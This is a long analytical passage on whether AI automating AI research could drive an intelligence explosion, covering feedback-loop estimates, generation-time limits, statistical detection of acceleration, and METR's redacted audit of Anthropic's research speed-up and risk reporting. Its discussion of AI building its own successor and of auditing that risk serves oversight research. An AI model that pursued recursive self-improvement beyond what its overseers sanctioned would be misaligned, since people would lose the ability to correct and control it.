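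The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second method therefore uses training computing power to help explain a quantity calculated from it, which makes its nearly perfect fit unimpressive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly off.

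The first estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give similar results, but calculating the price of computing power differently lowers σ to 0.89, just under the threshold. They also point out that adding training computing power to the equation changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if the first method were correct.

The dispute is mainly about how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can trust a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of that kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but a growing one could, because AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would in effect keep adding experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or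 both.

Computing power can also limit the value of a good algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing unless T also rises. The example may be too pessimistic about a world with a fixed supply of chips, because developers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs only because they expected to be able to do such runs. If they expected no new chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

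The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money for more chips. A shortage of computing power would therefore make AI progress depend on how fast the chip supply grows, but would not stop it. That would rule out a sudden explosion driven by software alone, though progress could still be as fast as today's.

### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of computing power, a company needs time to turn one AI system into the next. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around a model, months when a company trains a new model, and decades when engineers develop a new way of making chips. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, because in it each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next.

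Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and capability grows without limit over those rounds. Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, all the rounds finish within 24 months, and a gain of one point per round is enough for a mathematical singularity. If instead the second round takes a half of 12 months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the rounds still become arbitrarily short, but a thousand of them take 7.5 years and a million take more than 14. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains.

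A minimum generation time has the same effect, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He concludes that a mathematical singularity is harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest. However, growth can still eventually exceed any exponential, for example if every round takes one month and capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on.

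| Months | Steady growth of 10% a month | Growth that rises by 10 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 12 | 3.1-fold | 310-fold |
| 24 | 9.8-fold | about 81-million-fold |

The right-hand column eventually grows faster than any constant rate, but it is finite on every date. Its doubling time shrinks toward zero even though its generation time stays at one month, so a shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity. The accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model reaches infinity only because the model sets no minimum length for a round.

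Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) get a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* by adding a delay to Chan and colleagues' equation. If new software takes any fixed time to reach the AI researchers, software quality no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, software a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better about six months later, and a trillion times better about six months after that.

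Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will accelerate without ever coming near infinity. As AI takes over the work of developing AI, the time each generation takes falls from a human timescale to a machine one, and growth speeds up. When that time can fall no further, growth settles into a faster exponential and later levels off. If each generation brings the same proportional gain as before but takes a month instead of a year, twelve years of progress fit into one, which is still an intelligence explosion.

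To calculate an upper limit on the speed of an explosion, a sceptic needs both a minimum generation time and a maximum gain per generation. For example, if each generation takes at least three months and at most doubles capability, growth cannot exceed 16-fold a year. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would let outsiders make this calculation with real figures.

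An infinite value on some scales would also mean less than it seems to. A machine that never makes a mistake has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate is 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could reliably do the sorts of task in METR's tests, whatever their length, but it might still be worse than people at other things.

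### Naam's factor of five to ten

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, but he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. He also thinks OpenAI's own figures show how weak the loop is.

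Naam credits his chart of the loop's strength to a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' research group. Chan and colleagues cite the same economists as evidence that the gains are nearing the threshold. The model can support both readings because its inputs are so uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore continues if those points are enough to double research effort again, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

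Their figure of 9% for the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They also note that research depends on experiments as well as staff work. The table shows the results for other figures.

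| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Per point | Factor by which the loop is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2-fold (top of METR's survey of technical workers) | 4% | 3.6 |
| 1.6-fold (4-fold for staff, who supply a third of the effort) | 3% | 5.3 |
| 1.4-fold (bottom of METR's survey) | 2% | 7.3 |

The lower figures put the loop within Naam's range. A modest correction to engineers' own estimates of their productivity is therefore enough to change the assessment of the loop from "nearing the threshold" to "five to ten times too weak".

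Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't depend on surveys. Earlier research on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer implies that one extra point is worth roughly 15% to 35% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI.

| Share of budget spent on running AI | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
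|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 33% | 0.3 to 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 to 2.0 |

A share of 10% gives Naam's factor of five to ten. No company publishes its real share, but OpenAI's has been rising quickly. In July 2026 the company reported that the part of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI replaced all the staff and experiments still took two thirds of the budget, the share would be 33%, and the loop would be too weak by a factor of only 1.5 to 3.

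This method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently and that further spending on AI researchers stays as useful as before. If labour and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the value of extra AI researchers would fall as their number grew. The loop could then weaken again just as AI took over the research.

The assumed pace of algorithmic progress matters as much as the surveys do. With research inputs still tripling and a return of 9% per point, the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.5-fold a year, makes the feedback loop about five times too weak to sustain itself. The highest estimate, 10-fold a year, gives the loop a strength of about 1.2, so it would already be sustaining itself.

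Naam's factor is therefore a defensible estimate of the loop's present strength, near the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the data. It is a poor estimate of the loop's strength two years from now, because the return per point is rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

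The loop could also cross the threshold only temporarily. Suppose two steps of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI learns to make one of them a thousand times more efficient. Total efficiency then less than doubles, because the other step still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

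A company could deliberately weaken the loop by moving AI researchers to safety work. Li and colleagues say that, in Chan and colleagues' equation, moving a constant share of them only delays the singularity. Moving half makes the wait 2.6 times as long. Growth would become an ordinary exponential only if the share kept rising, to 47% when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

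### Patel's replies

An acceleration might also be limited to work that resembles AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in programming, mathematics and other tasks where a computer can check the answer, and slower gains elsewhere.

Patel argued against this picture in November 2026, in reply to readers who doubted his forecast. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check, and that better AI research improves AI in general. He argued that GPT-6 is also a narrow system, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He expects automated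 research to produce that much progress in one year.

Another reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a good measure, because an AI will exploit any flaw in it. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Others could be how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI that knew only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that new learning methods tend to spread to other uses. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many fields.

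Wu also doubted that AI could simply produce the data it needs. A study commissioned by Patel compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without knowing any other subject.

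These replies make it more plausible that AI can automate AI research and that the benefits will be broad. But the finding about data supports an explosion less than it seems to, because past progress from data doesn't show how much more is left. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains from filtering may come only once, while data for later training, such as new practice tasks, may be easier to keep producing.

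None of this settles how strong the loop is, because a loop can improve AI across the board and still be too weak to sustain itself. But Patel's forecast doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. GPT-3 and GPT-6 are about six years apart, and a loop with a strength of 0.83 would eventually make progress six times as fast as people and chips would achieve without it. (The same calculation gives 2.5 times at a strength of 0.6.) Companies would have to keep adding staff and chips in the meantime. On Naam's figures, the loop would need to become four to eight times stronger to reach 0.83, which is still below his threshold.

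When Smith introduced Naam's article on his blog, he called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. He has since grown sceptical that an explosion is the right focus for the debate about AI safety.

### How soon an observer could tell

Measurements could settle some of these disputes, but Ord shows that no stretch of data can prove whether growth will reach a singularity, because the answer depends on how growth responds to capability at levels nobody has observed. Whether progress is accelerating now is easier to determine, but still takes a lot of data.

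Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer needs to tell steady exponential growth from an accelerating loop, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In their version of Chan and colleagues' equation, improvements arrive at random times and each makes the software better by the same percentage. The observer records the waits between improvements. The average wait stays the same if growth is steadily exponential, but shortens with each improvement if the loop is accelerating.

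The number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% error, and ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. The exponent is 0.39, the difference between λ and β in Chan and colleagues' example. If each improvement is 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037. The formula then gives about 29, and an exact calculation gives 30.

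The first few improvements provide almost no evidence, because the expected waits have hardly changed and individual waits vary widely by chance. Total evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, so twice as many improvements provide eight times as much evidence. The next table uses an assumed initial software doubling time of about 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time until then | Pace of progress by then | Average time left before the singularity |
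|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the start | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

When progress comes in small steps, an observer can recognise acceleration while most of the time before the singularity still remains, but when it comes in a few large steps, progress may have become more than ten times as fast before anyone can be sure. Chance also makes the date of the singularity uncertain. In nine cases out of ten, it arrives after 13 to 21 months if each improvement is 10%, and after 10 to 32 months if each is a doubling.

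This observer has big advantages over a real one. They see every improvement, and they know in advance the normal rate of arrival and how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that someone who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, roughly 45 instead of 29. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. The observer also decides only once, because checking after every improvement would produce more false alarms. Real observers see product releases and company reports, not individual ideas, but they can use evidence that the calculation leaves out, such as how much of the research AI does.

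One of Naam's reasons for doubt is the lack of visible acceleration, and this result suggests how much weight to give it. After ten improvements of 10%, the best test still gives the wrong answer nearly 40% of the time. Someone who gave acceleration a 50% chance should lower that only to about 40% if the test then indicated steady growth. After thirty improvements, the same test result should lower it from 50% to about 5%.

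## Laboratory evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies can look for acceleration where outsiders can't, such as in unreleased models and records of experiments. In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine such evidence, and METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Readers can only partly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

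### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything not already public.

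The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes this as two years of benchmark progress at the earlier rate in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and different analytical choices give quite different results.

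| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Brinsa says that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. METR also offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

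METR also draws on the hidden evidence in its overall judgement. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true factor had been 1.3 or 3.

METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration is for October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. If the total factor is 2 and the 80% is a share of its logarithm, AI alone made progress 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. AI's contribution would be 1.14 if the total were 1.3 and its share were half, and 2.4 if the total were 3 and its share were 80%.

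### Which conclusions depend on the redactions

The redactions make the cause of the progress harder to judge than its pace. The public analysis gives an estimate of 1.9 and METR's final judgement is about 2, so the hidden evidence hardly changed the central estimate, though it made METR more confident that there was some acceleration. The 80% figure is much harder to assess. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI.

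In METR's interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of it, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if faster growth in training computation is ruled out, Anthropic may still have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests. It might have helped to know how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to examine this, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Progress could have sped up without any extra help from AI if the company had moved chips from safety to capabilities, though nobody outside the company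 has evidence that it did.

The finding most relevant to an intelligence explosion is the hardest to check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If correct, this counts against models in which a shortage of computing power soon stops the feedback loop. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR measured how well labour substitutes for experiments or just hadn't seen a bottleneck so far.

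### Salvaggio's objections

Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks favour problems with answers a computer can check, so scores can rise without similar gains in the judgement that research requires. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but were bad at choosing hypotheses and did not recognise when an approach had failed.

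This is a good reason not to extend METR's estimate to all kinds of work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and lists the difference between these and messier work as one reason it could have overstated the acceleration. The experiment is also compatible with METR's account that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described signs that this might change soon.

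Salvaggio also calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", which could make readers think Anthropic paid for it. METR took no payment, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its AI. Salvaggio also describes METR's 80% as the share due to AI assistance with code, but METR's estimate covers all the ways AI contributes to AI research.

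There are still reasons to worry about METR's independence. It needs the companies' permission for future work, and acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These disclosures help, but the more serious limit is that Anthropic decided what METR could see.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so it stood to gain if investors believed its research was accelerating. It also had a reason to understate the acceleration, because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently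 meet" it.

The company said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a method that doubled the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### What a summary can leave out

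A true statement in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how much the company thought AI was speeding up its research. According to that version, AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

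The private version also included Anthropic's view that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the full evidence would not simply have strengthened the case for acceleration. Readers would have learned far more from the estimate and its range than from whether it was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

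In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

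METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

This history makes METR's November assessment more credible, because an auditor that always agreed with the company would add nothing to the company's own statement. METR had faulted the company's reasoning in May, and in November it found that the public August report understated the acceleration. However, METR's wording is not always fully its own. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

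### Figures the companies publish

Anthropic publishes AI's share of its code and also the share of its research and development that AI does by itself, which was 26% in August. That share alone implies only a modest speed-up. If AI takes over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people do the rest at their old speed, the work finishes 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, or from work that nobody would have done before.

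AI succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of making training code run faster, a model released in May 2025 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up, while one that Anthropic had not yet released in April 2026 achieved about a 52-fold speed-up. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

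OpenAI's figures are less flattering and therefore more believable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for customers. By METR's definition, 46% success implies a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours for this work, about a tenth of the longest METR has measured on its own tasks.

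Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret. AI's ability grew more than the figures show if staff gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, and less if staff learned which tasks not to give them. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by giving every new model the same sample of tasks.

### From eight times the code to a research speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate by how much.

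His simplest formula is

U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total useful output. Kwa sets β at one half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.8. AI is then as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

It also assumes that extra code makes up moderately well for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa tests this by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work.

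| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The last column hardly changes, because researchers decide how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend the hours AI saves them on that other work. Coding must then have sped up by much more than eightfold, since they produce eight times the code in less time. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

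The result is much more sensitive to β. U is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable, and says he is very unsure of it. Anthropic could determine the actual share from old calendars or a short survey.

Kwa then adjusted for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, and got a central estimate of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thought a twofold gain was plausible but that Kwa had inferred too much from one measure. AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half the code might be nearly worthless, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Rush also questioned which employees the figure covered.

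Research speed depends on computing power as well as researcher output. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. The table shows the resulting research speed under both views.

| | Kwa's basic calculation | With Rush's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in code | 8 | 8 |
| Increase in useful code | 8 | 2.5 |
| Increase in researcher output | 2.8 | 1.6 |
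| Increase in research speed | 1.8 | 1.3 |

So eight times the code may mean research that is less than twice as fast. Rush's discounts are guesses, but Kwa's reply to the first is only partly convincing. Output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times, and Kwa doubts that newer models are much wordier than earlier ones. Long-winded code therefore probably isn't responsible for most of the recent growth, but that doesn't show the extra code was useful. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

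### How staff rate their own speed

Staff surveys give larger numbers than the code does. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. By October, staff in informal emoji polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

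Cotra argues that a number like this could be consistent with METR's estimate. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more training computation. If algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, and training computation kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

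The match with the polls is interesting but weak evidence. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging its effects.

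METR (2026) reported in February that such trials have become harder to run because programmers now dislike working without AI so much that they hold back tasks they might have to do by hand. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimates its value. METR therefore also uses surveys. In its May survey, technical workers reported a median speedup of 3 times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work (METR, 2026). Someone who hears only about the speedup would overestimate the gain in value.

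### Insiders as witnesses

The best argument for trusting insiders is that they see new models first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. This favours the insiders, but METR's evidence also came from Anthropic, so the report was not a fully independent test.

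Some insiders' forecasts don't depend on private evidence. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He bases this estimate on public information (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). That makes his argument easier to check, but his position at Anthropic adds less to it than one might assume.

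Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the views of the company's staff and the public. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in what they expected next. Access to unreleased models might help staff predict this better, but shared assumptions could explain their higher expectations just as well.

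Selection could explain part of the gap, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply to an AI company and stay there. For selection alone to turn 39% into 91%, those people would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to work at Anthropic. That is a strong effect, though not an absurd one for a company whose founders expected AI to transform the world. Technical knowledge probably explains some of the gap as well.

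Shared culture makes the number of believers less impressive. If the errors in n people's forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging the forecasts is only as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a thousand employees and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. Colleagues who see the same internal results and read the same messages could easily have a higher correlation.

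Financial interest is harder to allow for, because it doesn't always bias a company's statements in the same direction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow its improvement of AI. A company that only wanted to impress investors might not have asked for that. But the statement committed Anthropic to little, since the company had said it would slow down only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

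A dated forecast would be a better test. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research. METR found in October that AI was not yet making the most important contributions to training by itself, which leaves little time for the forecast to come true. If it fails, outsiders should give less weight to the company's other dated forecasts, even if progress is fast.

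### Insiders and outside forecasters

Outside forecasters appear to expect much slower progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals, those better than 90% of their peers, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

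These dates don't contradict the 91% of Anthropic's staff. A Nobel-level discovery requires extraordinary ability in one field, whereas the panel's milestone requires AI to beat strong professionals in every field, including jobs with little training data. One person could, without contradiction, be 90% confident of the discovery by 2030 and expect the broader milestone around 2050. The two surveys also measure different things. If every employee gave the discovery a 55% chance, all of them would "expect" it, but their average confidence would be only 55%.

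Neither survey asked about an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) put a more relevant question to experts and superforecasters: if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027, how likely is it that progress would become more than three times as fast? If Anthropic's staff and an outside panel both answered this question, their answers would show whether they disagree about the feedback loop or only about when automation will arrive.

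In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters or experts, which is a reason to trust the insiders over the outside panel, at least for the next year or two. Clark published his forecast 32 months before his deadline. Stretching that period by a factor of one to three, as Todd's figures for company leaders' promises suggest, gives a date between the end of 2028 and the spring of 2034. This correction is crude because errors about short-term products may not grow in proportion over longer periods. It also does not address what will happen after AI can build its successor.

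### What an auditor can pass on

An auditor can tell readers what it concluded, what kinds of evidence it saw, and whether the redactions mattered. METR did all three and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But an auditor's conclusion depends on both the evidence and what the auditor believed beforehand, and readers need to separate the two.

Auditors could help readers a great deal by publishing how confident they were before they saw the evidence, which would reveal no company secrets. Suppose they finish 80% confident that AI is causing most of a company's acceleration. If they started at 50%, the evidence favoured that claim by 4 to 1, and a reader who starts at 10% should move to 31%. If they started at 20%, the evidence favoured it by 16 to 1, and the same reader should move to 64%. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial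 acceleration, which suggests that the hidden evidence was fairly strong.

Auditors can't assess evidence the company never showed them, and they may misread what they do see. A second team with different expectations and access to the same files would offer some protection against misreading, which would be especially useful here because METR's own team disagreed. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without publishing methods that competitors could copy, though most readers would still have to trust someone else's judgement.

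The most valuable disclosure would be about what caused the acceleration, because the public evidence is weakest there. Anthropic could publish how its research staff and its computing power for experiments have grown since 2024. Setting the 2024 figures to 100 would keep the actual amounts secret, and the data wouldn't reveal how to build a better model. If both grew no faster after October 2025 than before, the case for crediting AI would become much stronger. If computing power for experiments had suddenly tripled, Tadepalli's explanation would look more plausible.

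Better surveys would help too, and in May METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. Companies could also commit to their internal forecasts before revealing them. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would perform. It could publish a digital fingerprint of such a forecast now, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document, and release the document a year later. Readers could then check how accurate the forecast had been, and after several rounds they could calculate how much confidence to place in the next one.
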